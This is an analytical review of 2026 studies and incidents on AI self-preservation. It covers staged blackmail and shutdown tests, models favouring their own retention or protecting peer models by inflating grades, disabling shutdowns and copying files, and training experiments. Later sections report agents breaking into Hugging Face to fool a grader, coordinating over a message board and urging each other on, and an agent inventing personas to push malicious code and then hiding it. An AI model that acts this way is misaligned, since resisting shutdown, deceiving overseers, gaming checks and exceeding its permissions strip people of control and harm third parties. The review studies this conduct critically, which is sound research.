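Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind researchers re-examined tests of this kind in March 2026 and found that blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the original goal. Without such language, which the researchers said businesses almost never use, the risk fell to almost nothing. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's version, in which most models blackmailed someone even when they had no assigned goal. Perhaps the deadline, the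 secret and the lack of other options were enough pressure in that scenario. The 96% is the rate for one model in a story that left it few other ways to stay on, so a company can't use it to estimate how often the model would blackmail its staff.

### Asking the same model from both sides

A model can also favor itself in less dramatic ways. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* by asking each model the same question in two roles. In one role, the model is the system a company already uses and is considering replacing. In the other, it is the proposed replacement. The two systems' test scores don't change between roles.

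Suppose the current system averages 80% on a set of tests and the new one averages 81%. In the first role, the model recommends keeping the current system because such a small gain isn't worth the trouble of switching. In the second, it recommends switching because the gain is valuable. Either recommendation could be reasonable, but the same model shouldn't make both, since the facts haven't changed. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model does make both:

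$$\text{SPR}=\frac{\text{scenarios where it keeps itself and also argues for itself as the replacement}}{\text{all scenarios}}$$

Migliarini and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios and tested 23 models on them. The replacement in these scenarios was better by up to 5 percentage points on average. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the models. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | Self-preservation rate |
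|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (without reasoning) | 77.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

A model that answered by coin toss would favor itself in 25% of scenarios, so the lower scores may reflect chance. It would also argue against itself in both roles in another 25%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b favored itself in 54.8% of scenarios and argued against itself in only 0.9%, so its answers weren't random.

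Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem. It favored itself in 3.7% of scenarios and argued against itself in 23.7%. When Migliarini and colleagues used the models' real names and published test scores, it accepted nearly every replacement at least half the time, including GPT-5, which scored much lower on a graduate-level science test. They suspect that its safety training overcorrected. A company that followed this model's advice about replacing it might end up with a worse system.

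### Self-preservation or arguing for a client?

The models often gave invented reasons to stay. In one example, a model's reasoning included the fact that the new system was better on all four tests, followed by a plan to mention stability and integration costs, neither of which was in the prompt. The bias was strongest when the two systems were less than two points apart and such excuses were most plausible. It persisted in a higher-stakes version where the current system was known to produce insecure or malicious code, with six models still having rates between about 31% and 78%.

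The models may have treated the role as a side to argue for, much as a lawyer argues for whichever client hires her. Her arguments don't show that she values the client's survival. The models didn't actually face replacement, and the prompt had just assigned them the "self" they defended.

Migliarini and colleagues tried to rule out ordinary caution by asking each model to judge the same scenarios as an outsider. The models' answers in the replacement role mostly matched their answers as outsiders, while their answers in the current system's role often didn't. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency comes mainly from the current system's resistance. But a model that always argues for its own side, as a lawyer would, could produce the same pattern. Suppose such a model would choose the replacement in 80% of scenarios when judging as an outsider. Its answers would match the outsider's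 80% of the time in the replacement role and only 20% of the time in the current system's role, although it is equally biased in both.

Other results give some evidence about the cause. Telling Qwen3-30B-Instruct that it should accept replacement cut its rate of bias from 76.6% to 32.1% of scenarios. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered the rate to 67.9%, and calling it a competitor raised the rate to 81.4%. When the systems had real names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. An agent that wanted its goals to survive might prefer a related system, but so might a model trained on a lot of marketing. Migliarini and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the preference comes from knowledge of product families or from deliberate tuning.

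More reasoning usually reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest, and switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B cut its rate from 85.6% to 41.6%. If the bias came from working out that survival is useful, we would expect more reasoning to increase it. But the scenarios give the model no task that its survival would serve, so longer reasoning may just lead it to rely more on the test scores.

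### Models that protect other models

The experiments described above threatened the model's own operation. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) studied what eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, do when another model faces shutdown.

Kahn describes the scenarios in an earlier version of the study, which covered seven models. The tested model works for a fictional company, where it has to grade another model's work or manage the server that stores the other model's files. If it does its job faithfully, the other model gets shut down. The prompt includes no instruction to prevent this and no emphasis on how important the task is. The tested model learns from documents it finds along the way how well the two have worked together.

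All the models interfered to some degree, by inflating grades, disabling shutdown controls or copying the other model's files to safety. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer model in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer model's files in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and saying the other model deserved an appeal.

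Neither of the usual explanations fits this well. A model pursuing only its task would have completed it without protecting the other model, and a model pursuing only its own interests had nothing obvious to gain by protecting another. The models did protect cooperative models more than uncooperative ones, which a defender of instrumental convergence could explain by saying that allies are useful. But they protected uncooperative models too, and the scenarios included no later project that the other model could help with.

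Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". A separate group later repeated the experiment with five of the models, using 50 runs per condition, and found the same pattern. Some rates were quite different, however, and Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20 percentage points. The group also replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across the four models it tried, protection of human and AI colleagues didn't differ significantly. This favors a broader reluctance to get a colleague removed over solidarity among AI systems.

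The presence of another model also changed how models responded to their own shutdown. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1% of trials when it was alone and in 31% when another model was present. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its shutdown would leave the other model without a partner. Testing Gemini 3 Pro only on its own would therefore have missed most of its shutdown avoidance, which seemed to come partly from concern for the other model.

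This weakens the inference from shutdown avoidance to self-interest. If a model is reluctant to let anything be shut down, its resistance to its own shutdown may just be an example of that general reluctance. A model that falsifies grades out of loyalty is still about as hard to supervise as one that does so to save itself, but the two would need different remedies. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models behave this way.

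### When a model suspects a test

All these scenarios are artificial, and models sometimes notice. People usually worry that a model will behave well in tests because it thinks someone is watching, and so look safer than it is. Some models in the study by Potter and colleagues did roughly this. They graded accurately when they expected monitoring and protected their fellow models when they didn't.

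Suspicion could also make a model look worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro often wondered whether the shutdown message in the math test was part of the puzzle. The DeepMind team found such thoughts in 33% of the episodes where Gemini had no advance warning and failed to comply, and in 89% of the smaller number where it was warned and still failed to comply. Showing that suspicion caused these failures would also require knowing how often Gemini had the same thought but complied.

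Migliarini and colleagues tested the effect of suspicion more directly. They searched the models' answers and reasoning for phrases such as "this is a test", which most models used in fewer than 1% of cases. In two models, they then used a technique called steering to adjust the internal activity associated with recognizing a test.

For Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing this activity left the self-preservation rate almost unchanged, at 56.2% compared with 56.7%. Increasing it lowered the rate to 39.9%. So this model favored itself less when it was more likely to treat a prompt as a test, but it rarely did so normally, which left little hidden bias for suppression to reveal. Results for the other model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, were less clear because its rate fell whether the activity was increased or suppressed, and varied by about 15 percentage points between ordinary runs.

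The researchers couldn't steer Claude Haiku 4.5, the model for which the answer matters most. Its self-preservation rate was low, and it mentioned being tested in 9.4% of cases and a conflict of interest or similar bias in 42.6%. These results could come from a model that noticed its own bias and corrected for it, or from one that recognized what the researchers were measuring and gave the answer they wanted. Palisade Research expects this problem to grow, because behavior becomes a less reliable guide to a model's motives as the model gets better at understanding its situation. It admits that behavioral tests so far have mostly shown what models can do under certain conditions, without explaining when or why they will do it.

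### A percentage of runs is not a percentage of goals

Palisade's 97% and the 99% in the simple theorem about random rewards are percentages of different things. The theorem gives the share of random goals for which avoiding shutdown is best. Palisade measured the share of trials in which a model avoided shutdown, and it gave every model the same kind of goal, a task that the shutdown would interrupt. Its result therefore doesn't show how many other goals would lead a model to avoid shutdown. Researchers could estimate this better by giving one model several hundred different tasks, including some it could finish before the shutdown or leave to a replacement, and counting the tasks on which it resisted.

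The differences between models also count against the claim that nearly every goal would make a capable AI resist. If that were true of these systems, resistance shouldn't depend much on which company trained the model or how the prompt was worded. Yet one sentence lowered GPT-5's rate from around 90% to zero. In the role-swap test, GPT-5.2-Chat had three times the rate of its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Chat. General ability doesn't explain the differences, since Grok 4 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have similar scores on the science test but are at opposite ends of the table.

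Defenders of the prediction can reply that it was always about more capable systems, and point out that the three most capable models in Palisade's test resisted the most when they had no instruction about shutdown. This is some evidence that resistance increases with capability, but other results go the other way. In a replication of the experiment on protecting colleagues, smaller models in one family interfered more often than larger ones, though the rate did not fall with every increase in size. More reasoning increased interference in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2.

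The best evidence for instrumental convergence in these experiments is Gemini's behavior rather than a trend. Gemini avoided shutdown when it had work left and accepted it when the work was done, as one would expect if it avoided shutdown only to finish the work. A general drive to survive would have led it to avoid shutdown in both cases. But this result is reassuring only for tasks that end. An agent whose job is to keep a website running or increase a company's sales is never done. Whether it lets people switch it off then depends on whether it puts their instructions ahead of the job, which developers can try to influence through training.

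## Experiments that train self-preservation in or out

If survival served nearly every goal, retraining an AI should seldom change whether it resists shutdown, because most goals it could acquire would give it a reason to keep running. Researchers can test this by trying to train the resistance in or out and measuring how much training that takes.

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models questionnaires about their preferences. Larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and models with more training on human feedback expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026). Training on human feedback rewards answers people like and is an ordinary way to make models helpful, but it also seemed to make them sound attached to survival. Palisade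 and others have since tested models in staged shutdowns instead of using questionnaires. However, they compared finished models, which differ in too many ways to show which part of training is responsible for the behavior. Several studies from 2026 change the training itself.

These studies use language models that outsiders can retrain or steer, ranging from 0.8 billion to 123 billion parameters. The results may not hold for the most capable systems. Many of the studies also measure what a model writes about shutdown, which may differ from what it would do with access to its own off-switch.

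### Teaching a model to argue for itself

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found that it takes little data to make a small model argue for its own survival. They fine-tuned (further trained) the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B on 1,362 example answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the original answers under instructions that made the assistant's continued operation a central value. Whenever shutdown came up, the assistant was to point out what would be lost, such as unfinished work or familiarity with its users, and suggest alternatives such as a delay. The instructions also told it to admit its conflict of interest and accept that people have the final say.

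The researchers then put the trained model through 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Another model played the people involved for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the conversation from 1 (compliance) to 10 (persistent and strategic resistance). Scores were highest when the training answers gave explicit first-person reasons to continue. In one comparison, the trained models averaged about 7.6 or 7.7, depending on which Qwen model had written those reasons.

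In one scenario, the model worked for a university help desk during a move to a new account system. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that the university keep it available. The judge gave this an 8 although the model neither refused nor deceived anyone, so a high score can mean persistent pleading. The scenarios were all conversations, and the model had no off-switch to tamper with.

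The model learned to defend its own survival by training on examples of an assistant doing so. Nothing in the training gave it a task that surviving would help it complete. This fits Amodei's view that models pick up motives, or at least the words that go with them, from text. But the researchers wrote this behavior into the data on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

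### Side effects of other training

Training data that never mentions shutdown can also change what a model says about it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for datasets of about 150 questions and answers that look ordinary but push a model toward one of eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown. In one of their methods, a language model writes datasets from short descriptions, and the researchers train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each dataset. The most successful descriptions are then edited and tried again.

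They found 6,575 datasets that increased the intended behavior. Of these, 72% also had the intended effect on all five other models they tried, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. Twenty-one machine learning researchers who read some of the datasets guessed their effects correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The large number of datasets doesn't show that ordinary training is likely to cause shutdown resistance, because Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with side effects and kept the ones that had them. Treating that number as a probability would repeat the mistake in the strict counting argument.

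The guessing study used 64 datasets, eight for each behavior, and about 67% of them raised shutdown resistance. Even if all eight datasets designed to raise it did so, about 35 of the other 56 must have raised it unintentionally. Ye and colleagues think this happened mostly because fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. If so, the low starting score was also a product of earlier training, not a neutral measure of what a language model does by default.

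The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again. They tested only single replies, so a higher score for resisting shutdown means the model more often wrote about resisting.

Training a model's character can also affect its attitude to oversight. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models to follow one of three lists of principles. The "virtuous" list drew on Aristotle and included honesty, justice and temperance, along with autonomy, dignity and the pursuit of excellence. The "subordinate" list focused on obedience to human authority, and the "generic" list on helpful and harmless answers. For each list, the researchers had a model criticize answers and rewrite them to fit the principles, then trained on the rewritten answers.

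At first, the safety examples were about ordinary misconduct, such as a user asking how to steal his grandfather's wallet. Even so, on 779 questions about matters such as power, wealth and freedom from monitoring, the virtuous models gave significantly more answers that the researchers considered risky, and the subordinate models gave the fewest. When the researchers trained a generic model further, virtuous examples raised the share of risky answers, subordinate examples lowered it, and more generic examples had no significant effect.

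Del Pinal and colleagues then checked whether the models' actions changed too. They used larger models, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large, in 240 simulated workplaces where the model learned from staff messages that the organization planned to replace it, require approval for its actions, or take away some of its tools. Virtuous models acted against these decisions significantly more often than subordinate ones. But the study counted anything from asking for reconsideration to blackmail as acting against a decision.

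This is better evidence than a questionnaire, but it doesn't justify the paper's title. The virtuous list already contained autonomy and self-worth, and a list that gave more weight to humility or legitimate authority might have had a different effect. The subordinate models were also more likely to help users with harmful requests, such as making weapons. A developer could therefore reduce resistance to oversight and end up with a model that is easier to misuse.

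### Rewarding correct answers

All of this training taught models to imitate examples. The argument for instrumental convergence is about systems that work toward an objective, so training that rewards success tests it more directly.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* describes such a test on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. The developers first trained it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. Last, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when an automatic check found its answer correct, as is possible with math and coding problems.

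The researchers gave each saved copy the same 76 written tasks, which tested whether the model would evade shutdown, copy itself, hack, deceive people, hide unwanted behavior or pretend to be aligned. In one task, the model is managing a five-day project when a team member falls ill. It has to write a progress report for a boss who may replace it if he thinks the project will fail. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the behavior being tested, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same responses as a check.

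| Stage of training | Responses that showed the behavior | How often the two judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 75% |
| After better and worse pairs | 38.2% | 64% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 55% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 78% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88% |

The rate rose early and then fell to less than half its starting value. Between the first row and the last, the model stopped showing the behavior on 13 tasks and started showing it on 3. If the training in between had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The rate for a larger, 32-billion-parameter model in the same family fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two stages.

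The rise in the second row is only weak evidence that training on pairs of answers encourages this behavior. In that stage, 18 tasks started producing the behavior and 8 stopped, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The peak is also uncertain, because the judges agreed on only 55% of responses at that point, and they would have agreed on about 50% by tossing coins.

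The final drop might be partly due to the researchers cutting off every response at 1,024 tokens, which is several hundred words. This model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so if reinforcement learning made the reasoning longer, more of the later responses would have ended before the model described what it would do.

The rate combines six kinds of behavior, so even a real drop wouldn't show whether shutdown avoidance became less common. The training also gave the model very little reason to seek survival or resources, because a math problem ends once the model answers it and nobody tries to interrupt. The result is evidence against the idea that any training for success makes a model more inclined to such behavior. It doesn't show what happens when developers reward an agent for finishing a week of work despite crashes and interruptions, which is the kind of training that seemed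 most likely to create resistance.

### Training it out

Some researchers have tried to train out self-interested behavior. A team led by Chloe Li trained Qwen3-32B on answers by Claude that reflected a philosophy of impermanence, and de la Fuente and Conmy studied how well the effect lasts. They measured the average rate of murder and exfiltration (sending data out without permission) in simulated scenarios, so the test covers simulated actions and not only opinions.

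The original model's rate was between 40% and 46%. Training on 9,963 of the Claude-written answers, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary answers by Qwen, reduced it to 4%. The effect depended on the order of training. In a separate run, a model trained first on the philosophy and then on ordinary answers ended up at 41%, about where it would have been without the philosophy.

They also gave two finished models from Li's team further ordinary training. One had learned the philosophy only from example answers, and at its worst point it lost 88% of the improvement. The other had first read synthetic documents about the philosophy, and it lost at most 39%. If the original training had cut the rate of bad behavior from 40% to 10%, for example, losing 88% of that improvement would bring the rate back to about 36%, and losing 39% would bring it to about 22%. They ran each case only once, so the exact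 percentages might differ in a repeat. Still, a company that trained this behavior out of a model and then taught it something harmless, such as a new writing style, would need to test for the behavior again.

Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples were enough to make one model argue for its survival and another much less likely to misbehave in its own interest. Some ordinary training was enough to undo the second change. These results are hard to reconcile with a prediction that ignores training data. A defender of instrumental convergence could answer that these models were copying a style, and that the argument was always about agents that choose actions by working out what would achieve their goals. That reply is fair for the future systems that defenders worry about, but it also makes resistance in today's models weaker evidence for the argument, since they may have copied that too.

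Mao proposes to remove the value that an AI places on its own existence. The target, which Mao calls existential indifference, has a formal definition. Take two states of the world, $s$ and $s'$, that differ only in whether the AI is running. Let $U$ be how much the AI values a state and $G$ how well its final goal is achieved there. An indifferent AI satisfies

$$U(s)-U(s')=G(s)-G(s')$$

Such an AI values its own operation exactly as much as that operation helps its goal. But the coffee robot already fits this definition, since it protects its off-switch only to get the coffee. Mao accepts that an indifferent AI may act to stay on when that serves its goal better than an available replacement would. He suggests a further constraint to keep the AI from including its own existence in such reasoning. Without that constraint, the proposal would remove a survival instinct copied from human text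 but not the instrumental reason to stay on.

Mao ran a narrower experiment, fine-tuning a model on 500 synthetic texts written to express acceptance of one's own end. The model's language shifted in the intended direction on all five measures Mao chose. These measures only assess wording, and a model could learn to sound calm about ending while still acting to prevent it. Mao discusses this possibility at length and considers such a model more dangerous the more capable it is.

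Researchers can also steer a model's internal activity instead of retraining it. Davaripour tested this on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, using choices between an answer that accepts a shutdown and one that keeps the process running. A detector first checked whether the question was about shutdown. If it was, and the model favored the answer that keeps the process running, the method tried five steering strengths and used the weakest that reversed the choice without disturbing the model's output too much.

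The steering reversed 2 of the 84 choices it could have reversed in the final test. This raised acceptance of shutdown from 39.6% to 40.6%, and none of the 192 answers to unrelated questions changed. In both cases, the model had already accepted the same shutdown when the two options appeared in the opposite order, so the steering removed an inconsistency more than it overcame a firm preference. Davaripour also didn't compare the chosen steering direction with a random one given the same five attempts. The low success rate may reflect the limits of one method on one small model, so it is poor evidence that shutdown avoidance is hard to change.

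### Agents with no preference about when they stop

In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues built on Thornley's idea of an agent that has no preference between a short run and a long one. According to Thorstad, they used reinforcement learning to train agents in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. They wanted each agent to choose at random between the available run lengths, and to do its job well whichever length it chose.

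Their reward function achieves this by giving less reward when an agent keeps choosing the same length. In a simplified version, an agent can earn up to 1 point per run, and each time it repeats a length, it earns 10% less than the previous time it chose that length. Over ten runs, an agent that always chose the long run would earn about 6.5 points, while one that chose each length five times would earn about 8.2. Training would therefore push agents toward an even split.

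The agents learned to choose almost evenly between lengths of operation and to perform almost as well as possible. The training changed their actions in a simulated world rather than their answers to a questionnaire. The result is a small working example of an agent that is good at its task and doesn't favor longer operation.

The measure of performance is lenient because it compares an agent only with the best possible result for a run of the same length. Suppose an agent could collect at most two coins in a short run and six in a long one. If it split its runs evenly between the two lengths and collected the maximum each time, it would get a perfect score with an average of four coins, though always choosing the long run would have given it six. That loss may be acceptable for an agent that doesn't resist shutdown, but it would matter to somebody who needs a job finished.

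A gridworld is also an unusually simple setting, because the researchers know every run length available to the agent and can reward it accordingly. An AI agent working in an office could affect how long it runs in many ways that its developers wouldn't think to include in training. It would have to apply the same neutrality to methods it had never seen before, such as a decoy button or a misleading email. And if the neutrality were as fragile as the philosophy of impermanence in Qwen3-32B, later training could remove it.

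## Incidents in which AI agents took access or resources without permission

In the staged shutdown tests and the retraining experiments, researchers designed situations to bring out self-preservation. In the summer of 2026, however, AI agents broke into other people's computer systems during tests of their hacking skill. Because these tests weren't about shutdown, the incidents are evidence of what agents go after when nobody has raised the subject of their survival. To interpret an incident this way, we need to know the agents' task, what they took, whether anything threatened their operation, and what investigators concluded about their aim.

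### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions prohibited any other route. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other.

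Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Some agents with impossible tasks found that they could leave each other messages in an internal service for installing software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

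The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of the company's data-processing servers, obtained internal credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken over someone else's rented server and used it as a base.

The agents didn't need any of this to pass the test, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore tried to find out how the grader worked and how to fool it, hoping Hugging Face's files would help. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have earned a perfect score just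 by submitting the flag it had calculated.

### What the agents' reasoning shows

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to analyze the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have more than one reason for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
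| Finding a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or earlier attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions, and calls attempts to look them up online a main cause of the incident. In both accounts, the agents broke in to pass the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

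The counts in the table are rough. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check them in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced them, was one of the two models that took part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analyzing, which could make the agent's motives look better than they were. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what caused its behavior.

Other evidence doesn't depend on interpreting the agents' motives. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. If the agents had wanted access for its own sake, those with easier tasks would have had the same reason to look for it. Part of the difference may arise because an agent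 that solves its task stops early and has less chance to find the message board. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if agents broke the rules mainly because they were stuck.

### Ten runs out of 122

The second case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models. The agents had to attack a simulated network, with a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests.

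In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

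AISI concludes that the agents acted this way to complete the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. But agents also went beyond the task in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI isn't certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. No agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's systems.

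Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. AISI counted 19 such actions, but many of them belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so dividing 19 by 122 (almost 16%) would overstate the share of runs that went wrong. If the runs are independent and have the same underlying rate, the 95% interval for that rate is roughly 4% to 14%. The table uses the same method for each group of models.

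| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 1% to 15% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 14% |

The overall figure is an average that depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. It would have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5. A better starting estimate for Mythos 5 in this challenge is its own rate of 21%. The other five models had no recorded cases, but their true rate could still be as high as 8%, so this doesn't show that they are safe.

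The runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. If four of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went wrong had gone wrong only because of what an earlier agent left behind, the share going wrong without that material would have been 5 out of 43, or 12%.

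### Seven hundred agents on one message board

The number of agents that attacked Hugging Face is much larger, but it's harder to turn into a rate. Of the 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 joined the attack, or 58%. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off, more than 90% joined. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and hasn't published the exact number. If there were 20,000, the attackers were 3.5% of them, and if there were 50,000, they were 1.4%. The low percentages are closer to the chance that an agent starting this test would end up in the attack, while the high ones are closer to the chance that an agent would join after meeting many others already doing so.

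Agents sometimes continued because of what other agents said or did. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent recognized that it shouldn't run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. A different agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

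When agents influence each other, each additional agent tells us less than an independent one would. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the choices of any two agents, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always do the same thing. For estimating a rate, $n$ agents are then worth only this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 1,200 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 10. The 95% interval around 58% would then be about 30% to 82%, instead of 56% to 61%. Adding more agents to the same board would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is also 10. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but the agents copied each other's plans and took each other's orders, so their choices were clearly not independent. To learn how often such an attack would happen, OpenAI would have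 to repeat the whole test many times, each time with a group of agents that couldn't reach the other groups.

On July 6, while repairing the software service, OpenAI erased an earlier message board without realizing how important it was. Agents built a new one two days later. This rough, accidental repetition suggests that the first board wasn't a fluke, but the second wasn't independent of it, because the model behind most of the activity had trained while the first board existed, according to OpenAI's technical report.

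For some incidents, we can't estimate how often agents behave this way. On May 8, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but it couldn't open them without internet access. It tried and failed to get online through a software service that OpenAI had provided for a different purpose. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in the same service asking other agents to upload it. Both cases help explain how the later incident began, but OpenAI doesn't report how many agents met a similar obstacle and stopped. Two cases would be a serious problem if that number were ten, but the behavior would be extremely rare if it were a million.

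Even a good estimate applies only to the conditions of the test. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The figures from both incidents describe agents with their usual safeguards removed, so a company can't use them to predict how often an ordinary product will misbehave.

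### Taking resources to finish a task

The two cases in May, the ten runs at AISI and most of the attack on Hugging Face fit the pattern of seeking resources to complete a task. The agents sought files, credentials or internet access to help them pass a test. OpenAI adds that some agents stopped considering their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. This unprompted behavior is the closest any of the incidents comes to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

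About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and all of them had the same kind of task, so the incident doesn't test instrumental convergence as a whole. It shows that one kind of goal, in one kind of model, can lead to large-scale resource-seeking, but not how many other goals would.

The agents in this incident pursued access that turned out to be useless, and Wijk and colleagues found that they often had no clear idea how it would help. This is the reverse of Gallow's billionaire example, in which people don't pursue something useful. A mistaken belief about the grader explains part of the agents' behavior, but a trained habit of searching for ways around obstacles could also produce it without much calculation. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe system settings became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that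 training then reinforced these attempts.

METR's investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to examine such questions, including whether developers can trace misbehavior to specific training runs. How the behavior arose matters more for predicting how the next model will behave than the number of agents that took part. If training rewarded the behavior, changing the rewards might remove it.

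### Agents that gave up their own runs

None of the incidents fits self-preservation well. In the Hugging Face case, some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their runs. For example, they tried to shut down their target programs to see whether easier versions would replace them. If the experiment failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. One agent got permission to go ahead on the condition that it accept "permadeath", which it did. An agent with plenty of computing budget left hesitated before a similar experiment, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

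The sacrifice was often small. Many of the volunteers had little budget left, and some believed they could no longer pass because they had already seen the flag. This supports the instrumental explanation, since it suggests that these agents valued continuing mostly for the chance of passing. An agent that valued running for its own sake would have had a reason to refuse even when its task was hopeless. One agent delayed its experiment for two hours, and its reasoning mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget. That could reflect some attachment to its own run or just reluctance to give up on the task.

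Agents also saved notes on the message board to preserve their work in case their machines were reset. The agent that started the board passed its findings to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger budget. An agent that only wanted its project to continue would do the same, without needing to outlast its successor.

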